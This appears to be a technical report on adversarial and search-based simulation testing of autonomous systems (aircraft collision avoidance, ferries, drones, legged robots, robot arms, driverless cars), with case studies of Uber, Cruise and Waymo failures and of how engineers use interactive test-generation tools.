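Large airliners carry a system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace the established system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X as part of the validation team.

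Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested ACAS X on large sets of simulated encounters. In a set of 75 million, the probability of a near mid-air collision (two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) was 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS. To learn how the remaining failures happen, Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to search for the most likely ones. The search controlled how the pilots flew, except that they always obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and each later one after three.

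The adversarial search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. The search made up to 2,000 attempts to steer each pair of aircraft into a near collision, so the 18 percent is not a failure rate.

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft swapped altitudes before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. The system later reversed the instruction, but the pilot's next delay left too little time. Other failures happened only when a pilot manoeuvred hard against an instruction before obeying it, turned fast while the other aircraft descended steeply, or climbed or dived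 suddenly towards an aircraft that was about to pass.

Pilots rarely fly like this. The sudden manoeuvres are even less likely than the simulation assumed, because ACAS X gives pilots an early traffic alert that the simulation left out. The designers could have made the system intervene earlier, but it would have issued more needless instructions.

The clearest software fault involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they pass above and below it. In the encounters the search found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same target climb rate, so they closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. The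 fault was therefore not a new discovery, but finding it without being directed to it was a useful check on the search method.

Lee and colleagues also used the differential version of their method to search for encounters in which only one of the two systems failed. Among 2,700 starting situations, they found 10 that led to a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they searched for the opposite, they found 22. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. The millions of random encounters are much stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer overall.

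The search also revealed the reasons for the differences. ACAS X waits longer before it issues an instruction, which reduces needless alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its instructions at a bad moment. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times and came too close on the third.

RTCA, a US standards body for aviation, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues write that their results contributed to the certification case. They report that the work helped engineers better understand the remaining risk, but they don't name any software change that followed from a newly found failure. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel write in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* that Lipkis and colleagues later used the method on a version of ACAS X for small drones and found failures that helped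 to refine it.

### A self-steering ferry in Trondheim

Vatle and colleagues applied the same method to milliAmpere 2, an electric ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim, Norway, during a three-week trial in 2022. They tested an earlier version of its navigation software, which follows a fixed route and avoids other boats only by changing speed. The researchers adapted a simulator that engineers had used for manual tests so that a search could steer the other boats and add errors to the ferry's estimates of their positions.

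In most of the first failures, a boat rammed the ferry after it had stopped. The researchers then counted a collision as a failure only if the ferry was moving, but some unfair tests remained. In one, a boat turned towards the ferry seven seconds before the collision and was travelling at 4.6 metres per second when it hit. At that speed, the boat covers 32 metres in seven seconds, while the ferry covers about 8 metres at its top speed. The ferry also updates its information about other boats only every four seconds, so a better choice of speed might not have prevented the collision.

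The collision counts include near misses because the simulator records a collision when the ferry enters a diamond-shaped zone around another boat. The zone extends 32.5 metres ahead of the boat and 22.5 metres to its sides and rear, to allow for the size of both vessels plus a safety margin.

The researchers compared two versions of the search, running 50,000 simulations with each. The first had access to the vessels' positions and headings and chose the disturbances directly, producing 4,493 failures (9.0 percent). The second had no access to this information and could only set the seed of the random number generator, but it still produced 4,035 failures (8.1 percent). A team whose supplier keeps the simulator's internals secret would therefore have found only slightly fewer failures in this scenario. The experiment did not include random sampling for comparison, so it is unclear how much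 either version gained from feedback.

Vatle and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that grew out of the ferry project, believe the results increase confidence in the ferry's behaviour. That is hard to accept without knowing how many of the collisions were avoidable. The researchers also point out a problem their search could not find. If an object blocks the route, the ferry stops and may wait there indefinitely, but the oracle records no failure because there has been no collision.

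### Drones and the flights they have already made

PX4 is an open-source autopilot for drones, with an add-on that detects obstacles and steers around them. Developers usually write tests by hand and run them in the field. *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) presents a tool that recreates a real flight in simulation from its log, then searches for more dangerous variations of it.

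They tried the first step on one flight of about 20 metres across an empty car park, with a cargo container in the way. The search varied the size, position and angle of a simulated box until the simulated drone flew nearly the same path as the real one. The greatest distance between the two paths averaged about 1.1 metres. Repeated simulations of the same test differed from one another by about as much, so the match could hardly have been closer.

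The second step started from a simulated flight past a building, in which the drone stayed at least 3.4 metres away. The search moved a second obstacle of the same size around the scene. In all ten runs it found a position that caused crashes, which took about 37 attempts and four hours of computing on average. With the obstacle in these positions, the drone crashed in about a quarter of the simulations, and in 84 percent it either hit an obstacle or came within 1.5 metres of one.

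The most dangerous position left a wider gap between the obstacles than some safer positions did. At the positions the search found, the drone took different paths in different runs of the same test, but when the obstacles stood closer together, it reliably took a safe route around them. An engineer making the test harder by hand might well have narrowed the gap and missed the dangerous positions.

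Khatiri and colleagues did not compare their tool with random placement or with variations written by engineers, and did not fly the dangerous scenes with a real drone. A later study with the same tool, *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), did more to account for outcomes that vary between runs. It simulated every test nine times and collected about 5,000 flight logs.

Since 2024, a yearly competition has also let researchers compare their tools on PX4's obstacle avoidance. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) describes the rules. Each tool receives a flight route and places boxes in a 70 by 40 metre area. It scores points for tests that bring the drone close to a box and for tests that differ from one another.

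The overall winner in 2025 generates obstacles pseudo-randomly, which is not search in the sense used here. According to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), it checks the obstacles in a simplified simulator that runs about ten times as fast as the full one, then runs only the promising tests in the full simulator. In this contest, a fast, simplified model of the drone's behaviour was evidently more useful than feedback from earlier tests. However, the field was small, as *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 UAV Testing Track* (2025) lists only two entries and a baseline for one of that year's two events.

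Shrinah and colleagues replaced the simplified simulator with a neural network. They used 2,716 random tests to train and validate it to predict how close the drone would come to an obstacle, then used it to filter new random tests. On average, 42 percent of the selected tests brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10 percent of unfiltered ones. At these rates, filtering saves between seven and eight simulations for each dangerous test found, so after about 360 dangerous tests it has saved as many simulations as were used to train and validate the network. The researchers trained the network on a single route and shifted and rotated other routes to match, but its predictions carried over less well to routes on which the drone flew differently. They claim only that the tool's results are competitive with those of the 2024 to 2026 entries.

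### A walking robot's route planning

Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) later spent three months adapting the drone search tool to ANYmal, a four-legged robot that the Swiss company ANYbotics makes to inspect industrial sites. They describe the work in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*. ANYbotics' engineers had designed their navigation tests by hand. Khatiri and colleagues wrote five starting scenarios, such as a corridor and a pair of boxes, and the tool changed the obstacles to make the robot pass closer to them.

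A pilot project tested two experimental robot navigation algorithms. The robot failed a test if its safety system stopped it close to an obstacle or if it ran out of time.

| Algorithm | Tests | Reached the goal | Safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 429 generated against A | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| B | the same 429 | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| B | 422 generated against B | 68.3% | 11.1% |

Algorithm A had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres, either going too close to the obstacles or failing to enter gaps that were wide enough. The first two rows exaggerate B's advantage, because the search generated those tests to expose A's weaknesses. B still did far better when each algorithm was run on the tests generated against it.

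The evidence is weak for the researchers' further conclusion that the search adapted to B's own weaknesses. B's success rate fell by only three percentage points on the tests meant to defeat it, which chance could easily explain, and in one of the five scenarios it rose from 69 to 90 percent.

ANYbotics then used the tool for six months. Its engineers generated tests against the current release, studied the failures, and ran the same tests on four candidates for the next release. The results are confidential, so the public evidence is a survey of eight engineers, only three of whom had used the tool much themselves. All eight rated it better than manual design at finding hard-to-predict corner cases, and half found its scenarios more challenging than their usual manual tests. One said they would not release a navigation algorithm without it.

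Field tests of the current release revealed two new types of failure during the same period. The engineers asked for test suites aimed at these failures so that they could study them in simulation. The search therefore produced variations of types of failure that people and real robots had already found. The simulated scenes contained only simple fixed shapes, and the engineers suggested adding moving obstacles, stairs and realistic sensor noise.

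### Controllers that learned to walk

The ANYbotics tests covered the robot's navigation but not its leg control. Many walking robots now use neural networks to control their legs, and a well-trained network fails so rarely that there are few failures to guide a search. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), using a simulated humanoid and a simulated car. They trained a second network on the failures of weaker versions of the same controller, then used it to pick the starting conditions most likely to make the final version fail.

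The method found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing, which could miss them entirely even with as much computing as the training had used. It assumes that a finished controller still fails in situations similar to those in which weaker versions failed. If the last stage of training introduces a new weakness, the second network has no examples of it. Learning from rare failures is still difficult, although the controllers of 2018 are long out of date.

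In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi and colleagues attacked more capable controllers for four-legged robots. Earlier tests had shown that such robots could withstand noisy sensors and pushes. Shi's team trained an attacker to choose a sequence of small disturbances, each timed to make the next more effective, and even state-of-the-art controllers failed badly. The team repeated attacks on a real robot. This check matters more for legged robots than for drones, because a fall in simulation may result from badly modelled contact between foot and ground. The researchers also used the attacks to retrain the controller and make it more robust.

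### Robot arms that follow instructions

For robots that take instructions, the scenario library is a handwritten list of instructions. Karnik and colleagues argue in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, first released in 2024, that such lists miss many difficult phrasings, and that tests based on them usually check only whether the robot completed the task, not whether it damaged anything. They showed a vision-language model the scene and had it write varied, difficult instructions that suited the objects there. Leading robot models of the time failed or behaved unsafely when given these instructions.

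These failures need sorting as much as simulated crashes do. If a robot succeeds when told to "place the cup next to the plate" but fails when told to "put the cup by the plate", its developers have a clear fault to correct. When an instruction is ambiguous, two reviewers may disagree about whether the robot failed.

In *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar and colleagues varied what the robot sees instead of what people tell it. Their method edits images from a real robot's camera to change the lighting, the background or the objects on the table. It then measures how unfamiliar the edited images are to the robot's control network and predicts how often the robot would succeed. The method doesn't need a simulator to model contact between gripper and object, but it can't reveal failures that depend on contact alone, such as dropping a slippery bottle that looks like any other.

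The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on real robots under twelve altered conditions. Predicted and actual success rates differed by a little under 19 percentage points on average. A predicted success rate of 70 percent could easily mean an actual rate of 51 or 89 percent, so the predictions can't replace hardware tests before a release. They did show the team where to collect more training data, and retraining on data from the conditions with the lowest predicted success rates raised actual success rates two- to sevenfold.

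## What failures on public roads show

When a driving system fails in public service, the failure has got past every test its developer ran. Accident investigations and recall reports describe such failures in detail but seldom list those tests. A US recall report has entries for the defect, its cause, the safety risk, the chronology and the remedy, but none for earlier testing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed about school buses, Waymo writes only that it released its fix "following successful validation". After a fatal crash in 2018, US accident investigators recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated cars on public roads to submit safety self-assessments, which had been voluntary. NHTSA (2020) acknowledges the recommendation in its reply.

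Outsiders can therefore only infer whether an adversarial search or a library scenario would have found a given failure, and hindsight makes the answer look more obvious than it was. The records also leave out every failure that testing caught, so they can't show how well any method works overall.

### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had a safety operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had computed. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

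| Time before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | unknown object | stays still |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between the two |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | rides along the next lane |
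| 1.5 s | unknown object | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could no longer calculate that she was moving across the road. The label also determined which path the software predicted for her, and it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. For pedestrians away from a crosswalk, it did not include crossing the road as a possible goal. It could still predict such a crossing from the speed of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

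When the software finally detected the danger, the car was about 22 metres away. Based on the recorded speeds, the car would have had to decelerate at about 8.4 metres per second squared to stop in that distance. The software's limit was 7, although the car could manage about 9 on that road. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing factor.

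Uber already knew, without using a search algorithm, that people cross roads outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and several operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Their training included a closed course with motorised dummies that they had to watch for. Uber used this knowledge to train its operators but did not include it in its software requirements, so the most likely classification is a missing requirement.

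A library entry with a pedestrian crossing between junctions would probably have exposed the problem if the test had included the sensors and the software that interprets them. Many simulators leave these out and give the planning software a correct label instead. With that label, the software might have predicted the pedestrian's path from her speed and passed the test. A search over her walking speed and starting point in such a simulator would have missed the failure for the same reason. To find it, the search would also have had to include labelling errors, much as adaptive stress testing includes errors in measured position and speed.

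### What the car did after the collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car slowed only slightly before hitting her, then ran over her and stopped. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, it then drove on to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph. It had not detected that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

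Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, as reported in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The car therefore pulled over, when it would have stayed where it was if the software had classified the collision correctly. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that Cruise had designed the pull-over for safety, to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The woman survived with severe injuries. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, and NHTSA quotes the company's explanation that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground".

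Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, but *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that it had several ways to avoid hitting her. According to the paper, the car's software could not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit, and lost track of her afterwards.

Whoever is right, many search tools would have had difficulty finding this failure. In adaptive stress testing, a run ends at the first collision, so the search would never have reached the second manoeuvre. Tools that discard unavoidable crashes might have discarded this one too, along with the avoidable dragging that followed. To find the failure, a search would have needed a simulation that continued after the impact, a model of a person under the car and out of the sensors' view, and an oracle that counted any further movement of the car as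 a failure.

The failure therefore seems to come from both a missing element in the model and an incomplete requirement. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for confirmation from remote staff before it moves again, a requirement that could have prevented the dragging. An engineer could have tested this with a single library entry in which the car has just hit a dummy and must stay where it is, but the difficulty was thinking of a test that begins with a crash.

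### Waymo's recalls

When a company recalls driving software, the cars usually stay in service. The company reports the defect to NHTSA and updates the software, sometimes before filing the report. Recall counts are large because every car with the same software has the same defect.

| Recall | Vehicles | Behaviour | Likely kind of failure (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,212 | Minor crashes with gates, chains and similar obstacles | Missing element |
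| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out | Unforeseen combination |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Detected a flooded lane, slowed down and drove in | Missing or wrong requirement |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway construction zones | Missing element and wrong requirement |

The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that the 2025 recall followed a series of minor crashes with obstacles in the road, but little detail is available. A chain across an entrance is thin and hangs between two posts, so a simulator built around vehicles and people might well not include one. Engineers could have added a chain after the first crash, and a search could then have varied its height, sag and lighting.

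The school bus defect arose from two parts of the software that were each reasonable on their own. Waymo's cars are designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. This feature had caused no known trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this between late September and mid-November, and of no collisions.

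This is an unforeseen combination, and the software already had the right rule in some form, since the cars stopped or slowed down first. A test with a stopped school bus would probably have caught the change if engineers had run it on the August release, kept the bus stopped long enough and failed any car that moved too early. Such a test would not belong in the library that Kusano and colleagues describe, which covers conflicts that call for urgent braking or steering, though Waymo may have had a school bus test elsewhere. A search could have found the failure by varying how long the bus stood still and where the car stopped, but only with an oracle that included the traffic law, because a search for collisions would have passed every run.

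In the flood case, the software detected the hazard but responded badly. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep and continued at reduced speed. The Next Web (2026) reported that nobody was hurt.

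A search whose simulator treated water as a wet surface would have gained little from more variation in depth or speed, because it would have counted driving through the water as a pass. A library entry with an expected result such as "stop before the water" could have exposed the failure, but only if someone had decided that stopping was right on a fast road, where it also risks a rear-end collision. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

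Two problems led to the construction zone recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, five of them on 19 April 2026, in which cars did not recognise signs for a closed ramp and drove into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. They had either failed to recognise the works or given too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began sending out new software on 16 June, and had updated the whole driverless fleet by 29 June.

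The Phoenix failures suggest that the tests did not include a ramp closed by signs, and a search could not have added one. The Bay Area failures may have involved a wrong requirement, because the software has to rank hazards and someone had ranked these badly. A test can expose the bad ranking only if it includes both a closed lane and another hazard. A search could have combined the two if both were in the model.

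Testers sampling ordinary trips at random would have needed about 600,000 trips, by the rule of three, for a 95 percent chance of seeing one of these failures. A Waymo spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company provides over half a million trips a week, and at that rate the 13 known events amount to about one in 200,000 trips. But five cars failed in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another, so the failure was probably common once a car reached the closure. A few tests written for closed ramps and lanes would have had a good chance of finding it.

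As with the ferry in Trondheim, a test that checks only for collisions would miss a car that stops when it should move. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a page on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 and held up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes.

### Recalls and crash rates

Waymo's crash record looks much better than this list of recalls. The Los Angeles Times cites company data from 170 million driverless miles showing that Waymo's cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo also claims, according to Head Topics, that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Fault is still open to debate in some collisions. For example, NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car hit a child near a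 school in Santa Monica, California.

A large reduction in injuries would be easy to detect over Waymo's 170 million miles, because human drivers would cause about 130 reported injuries in that distance at the US average that Kalra and Paddock used. The distance is still short of their minimum of 275 million miles for deaths. Waymo also changed its software many times over those miles, and the comparison with human drivers depends on how well the human figures match the roads and hours that its cars drive.

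Crash rates leave out some of the failures that lead to recalls. None of the school bus incidents in the 2025 recall counts towards a crash rate, because nobody was hit. A fleet can crash much less often than human drivers do and still repeatedly break a rule that protects children. Low crash rates are good evidence of safety in everyday situations but weak evidence of safety in rare ones such as floods.

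### From an incident to a library entry and a search

After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how its emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off, would have responded. Its engineers used video of the crash to create 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours the system. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

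Uber ran its September 2018 software in a simulation of the original crash. It recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber tested only whether the same crash would happen again, whereas Volvo's variations also covered similar crossings.

Engineers can turn an incident into a lasting test in much the same way:

1. They rebuild it from the car's log as a concrete scenario and run the software that failed. If that software now passes, the simulation lacks something that mattered on the road.
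2. They widen it into a logical scenario for the library.
3. They write down what the car should have done, as the test oracle.
4. They start a search from the recorded values. The margin there is already negative, so the search can explore how far the failure extends and what else sets it off.
5. They repair the software, run the original scenario again and repeat the search, because the new version may fail at different values.

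Suppose, with invented figures, that a car's software wrongly classifies the car as blocking a school bus once it has waited 20 seconds for the bus. A library test in which the bus stops for 12 seconds would miss this failure. If engineers let the stop vary from 5 to 60 seconds, almost three out of four randomly sampled runs would expose it.

A search might do no better here. If the margin is the time between the lights going off and the car moving, it stays at about one second for every stop shorter than 20 seconds, then suddenly turns negative for longer ones. Engineers with access to the software could use its estimate of whether the car is blocking the bus, which rises before the car moves. But the choice of algorithm matters much less in this example than including the waiting time as a parameter and the law in the oracle.

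### School buses after the fix

By October 2025, Waymo's engineers had records of its cars illegally passing school buses, an explanation and a proposed fix. They validated a software update and installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. When Waymo announced the recall in December, it said it believed the fix was sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, kept recording violations, and the school district had documented 23 by late January (Education Week, 2026).

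NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of one such failure. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

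The immediate cause of this January incident was a human agent's wrong answer, whereas the defect in the recall had made cars move off in September because their software classified them as being in the way. The January software could therefore pass a library test for the September defect and still drive the car past the bus. To reproduce the January failure, engineers need a simulated agent who sometimes makes mistakes, which a model of roads and vehicles would not normally include. They also need a requirement for what the car should do when the agent's answer conflicts with what its cameras show.

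On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency's filing states that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo had finished the update. The query, which is not a finding that the remedy failed, will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

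The incident rate may have fallen after the fix even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and almost another year passed before the query. If 20 incidents had occurred in the first period and 30 in the second, 60 percent would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. Allowing for school holidays would make the fall somewhat smaller, and so would a count that ended well before November 2026. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. The update may have removed all or most of the original defect while other causes remained.

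Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. Even if the problem has since been solved, violations continued for weeks or months after Waymo had identified the scenario and repaired the software, and the repair had passed Waymo's own validation.

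## How the work is divided between search tools and safety engineers

After Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, its engineers had to find the cause, write a fix and judge whether it was ready for release. A search tool could have found more examples of the failure, but the engineers would still have had to do those three jobs. Trials with practitioners show which other tasks stay with engineers and which new ones a search tool creates. Most of these trials were small, and the tool's developers usually ran them.

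### The cost of writing an objective function

*Evolutionary functional black-box testing in an industrial setting* (Vos, Lindlar and colleagues, 2013) reports two case studies on systems from series production, one at Daimler and the other at the German engineering company Berner & Mattner. Vos and colleagues concluded that evolutionary search could handle industrial systems and that companies could apply it. But they considered the long time needed to write the objective functions a significant obstacle to wider use, even though the results made up for it in some cases.

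According to *Transferring Interactive Search-Based Software Testing to Industry* (2018), which summarises the study, users also needed some skill in evolutionary computation to define and refine an objective function. A company would have to train its engineers or keep researchers on hand.

The refining takes time because a search optimises only what its objective function measures. An engineer testing a parking function might begin by minimising the distance between the car and the vehicle behind it. The search could then return parking slots too short for any car. If the engineer sets a minimum length, the next search might return runs in which the car aborts the manoeuvre halfway into the slot. Each correction requires another batch of simulations and someone to look through the results.

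Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer needs two eight-hour days to get an objective function right and half an hour to write a test by hand. The engineer could have written 32 tests in the same time. The team can reuse both on later versions of the software, but a search can also use the objective function to generate new tests when a software change makes the old ones irrelevant. Writing an objective function is therefore more worthwhile for a software function that changes every month than for one that the company will test once.

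### Letting engineers steer the search

*An Initial Industrial Evaluation of Interactive Search-Based Testing for Embedded Software* (Marculescu, Feldt and colleagues, 2014) describes a way for engineers to adjust an objective function without writing one. The researchers worked with an unnamed maker of off-highway vehicles and components, whose engineers know their machines better than they know software testing. The module under test, SoftRamp, turns sudden changes in a signal into gradual ones, for example to protect a motor that moves a mechanical arm. Each test consists of five settings and an input signal of 15 values.

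The researchers and the company agreed on eleven objectives. They include the highest output, the steepest rise, the number of times the output crosses zero, and how much a test differs from earlier ones. The tool scales each result by the range of values seen so far and adds them up:

score of a test = Σ (weight × scaled result).

Engineers set each weight between 0 and 1 with a slider. Suppose test A scores 0.9 for its steepest rise and 0.2 for zero crossings, while test B scores 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 1 for the rise and 0.5 for the crossings, A totals 1.0 and B totals 0.8. If an engineer who is more worried about oscillation swaps the weights, A totals 0.65 and B totals 1.0, so the search moves towards tests like B.

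The algorithm keeps a population of 100 tests. To make a new one, it takes the difference between two existing tests, adds 0.7 times that difference to a third, and mixes the result with another test. After 300 steps it pauses and plots the latest two generations. The engineer can then open any test to see its input and output, save it for later, and change the weights before restarting the search.

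Five of the company's engineers tried the tool for about 15 minutes each, and four completed the trial. All four said they would use it regularly, and three said they would add some of its tests to the regular suite. Two considered the tests comparable in quality to handwritten ones, one disagreed and one had no opinion. All four agreed that the tests examined different and important behaviour. One engineer had found a test with large oscillations in the input, which he called "something a human tester may not think to check for".

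The engineers also steered the search in different ways. One concentrated on extreme values because he had found most faults there in the past. Another compared pairs of tests that differed in only one objective, and a third changed the weights often and looked for outliers. The tool supported all of these approaches, but two engineers using it on the same module might produce quite different tests. The trial was also short, so it shows more about the engineers' first impressions than about the faults found.

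### A larger comparison with tests made by hand

*Tester Interactivity makes a Difference in Search-Based Software Testing* (2015) reports a controlled experiment with 58 master's students. Each student spent 45 minutes writing tests by hand and 45 minutes using an interactive search-based tool, in random order. They tested a software library that groups points on a plane into clusters, so the results apply only indirectly to control software.

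The students saved 4,154 generated tests and 461 made by hand. The researchers described each test by six measurements of the library's behaviour, such as the number of clusters and the number of steps needed to find them. They then sorted the tests into six groups, each containing tests with similar behaviour.

| Group | Generated tests | Tests made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 502 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,392 | 0 |
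| 3 | 60 | 293 |
| 4 | 2,200 | 35 |
| 5 | 0 | 75 |
| 6 | 0 | 58 |

About 46 percent of the generated tests are in groups with no handmade tests, and 29 percent of the handmade tests are in groups with no generated tests. The larger number of generated tests does not explain this separation. If both methods had spread their tests across the groups in the same proportions, group 2 would have contained about 150 handmade tests and group 5 about 680 generated ones.

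The researchers chose the number of groups arbitrarily and did not measure how many faults the tests could find. The experiment therefore supports using both methods for variety, but it does not show that the extra variety improves the software. Groups 5 and 6 also show a drawback of fixed objectives. The tool pushed every measurement in a set direction, for example towards fewer clusters, while students working by hand could go the other way.

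Steering did not improve the scores either. When the researchers reran the search with equal, fixed weights, it generally came closer to the objectives than the students had. They argue that steering is useful because engineers rarely know the right weights in advance. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Students rated the interactive tool as more mentally demanding after the first session. After the second, when everyone had used both methods, only the difference in effort was still statistically significant.

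### Failures that engineers overlooked

A search can produce a test that reveals a fault without anyone noticing the fault. *Transferring Interactive Search-Based Software Testing to Industry* describes a later version of the tool, which the researchers tried on another module from the same company. They made 15 faulty copies of the module, three for each of five common types of fault, such as a changed constant. In the laboratory, the search produced tests on which every faulty copy behaved measurably differently from the original.

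Three engineers then used the tool on five of the faulty copies. Their tests also made all five behave differently from the original, but the objectives displayed by the tool often did not show the difference. For some copies, the objectives showed it in only one engineer's tests. The researchers detected the remaining differences with additional measures that they calculated afterwards and the engineers never saw.

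One of these measures compared the module's reset input with an output that signals when the module is passive. In the tests this search generates, the two should almost always match, so a mismatch suggests a fault. Someone has to know both the module and the search method to come up with such a check.

The engineers quickly learned to steer the search but struggled with the display, which spread a lot of information over many graphs and did not show why a test had received its score. They overlooked the features that made some tests unusual, so they could not judge whether the behaviour was correct. The researchers concluded that the tool did not present its findings clearly enough for practical use. They had not yet tried it in a live project.

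Detecting faults by comparison also requires a correct version of the software. Engineers testing a new module don't have one, though they can compare an updated module with its predecessor and decide whether each difference is intended. The two trials at this company suggest that a display showing what was unusual about each test would have helped its engineers more than a better search algorithm.

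### Hundreds of critical scenarios at Volvo Cars

In *Critical scenario identification for realistic testing of autonomous driving systems* (2022), Song, Tan and colleagues connected a search tool to Volvo Cars' own simulator and tested early versions of two functions, one that drives the car in its lane in slow motorway traffic and one that parks it between two vehicles. They call a scenario critical if one of its measurements crosses a set threshold.

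For the motorway function, the measurements were time to collision and jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. Two search algorithms each ran for 300 iterations. One found 95 critical scenarios and the other found 45. Only 28 of the 95 involved a low time to collision. The other 67 were critical solely because the car accelerated or braked too abruptly for comfort.

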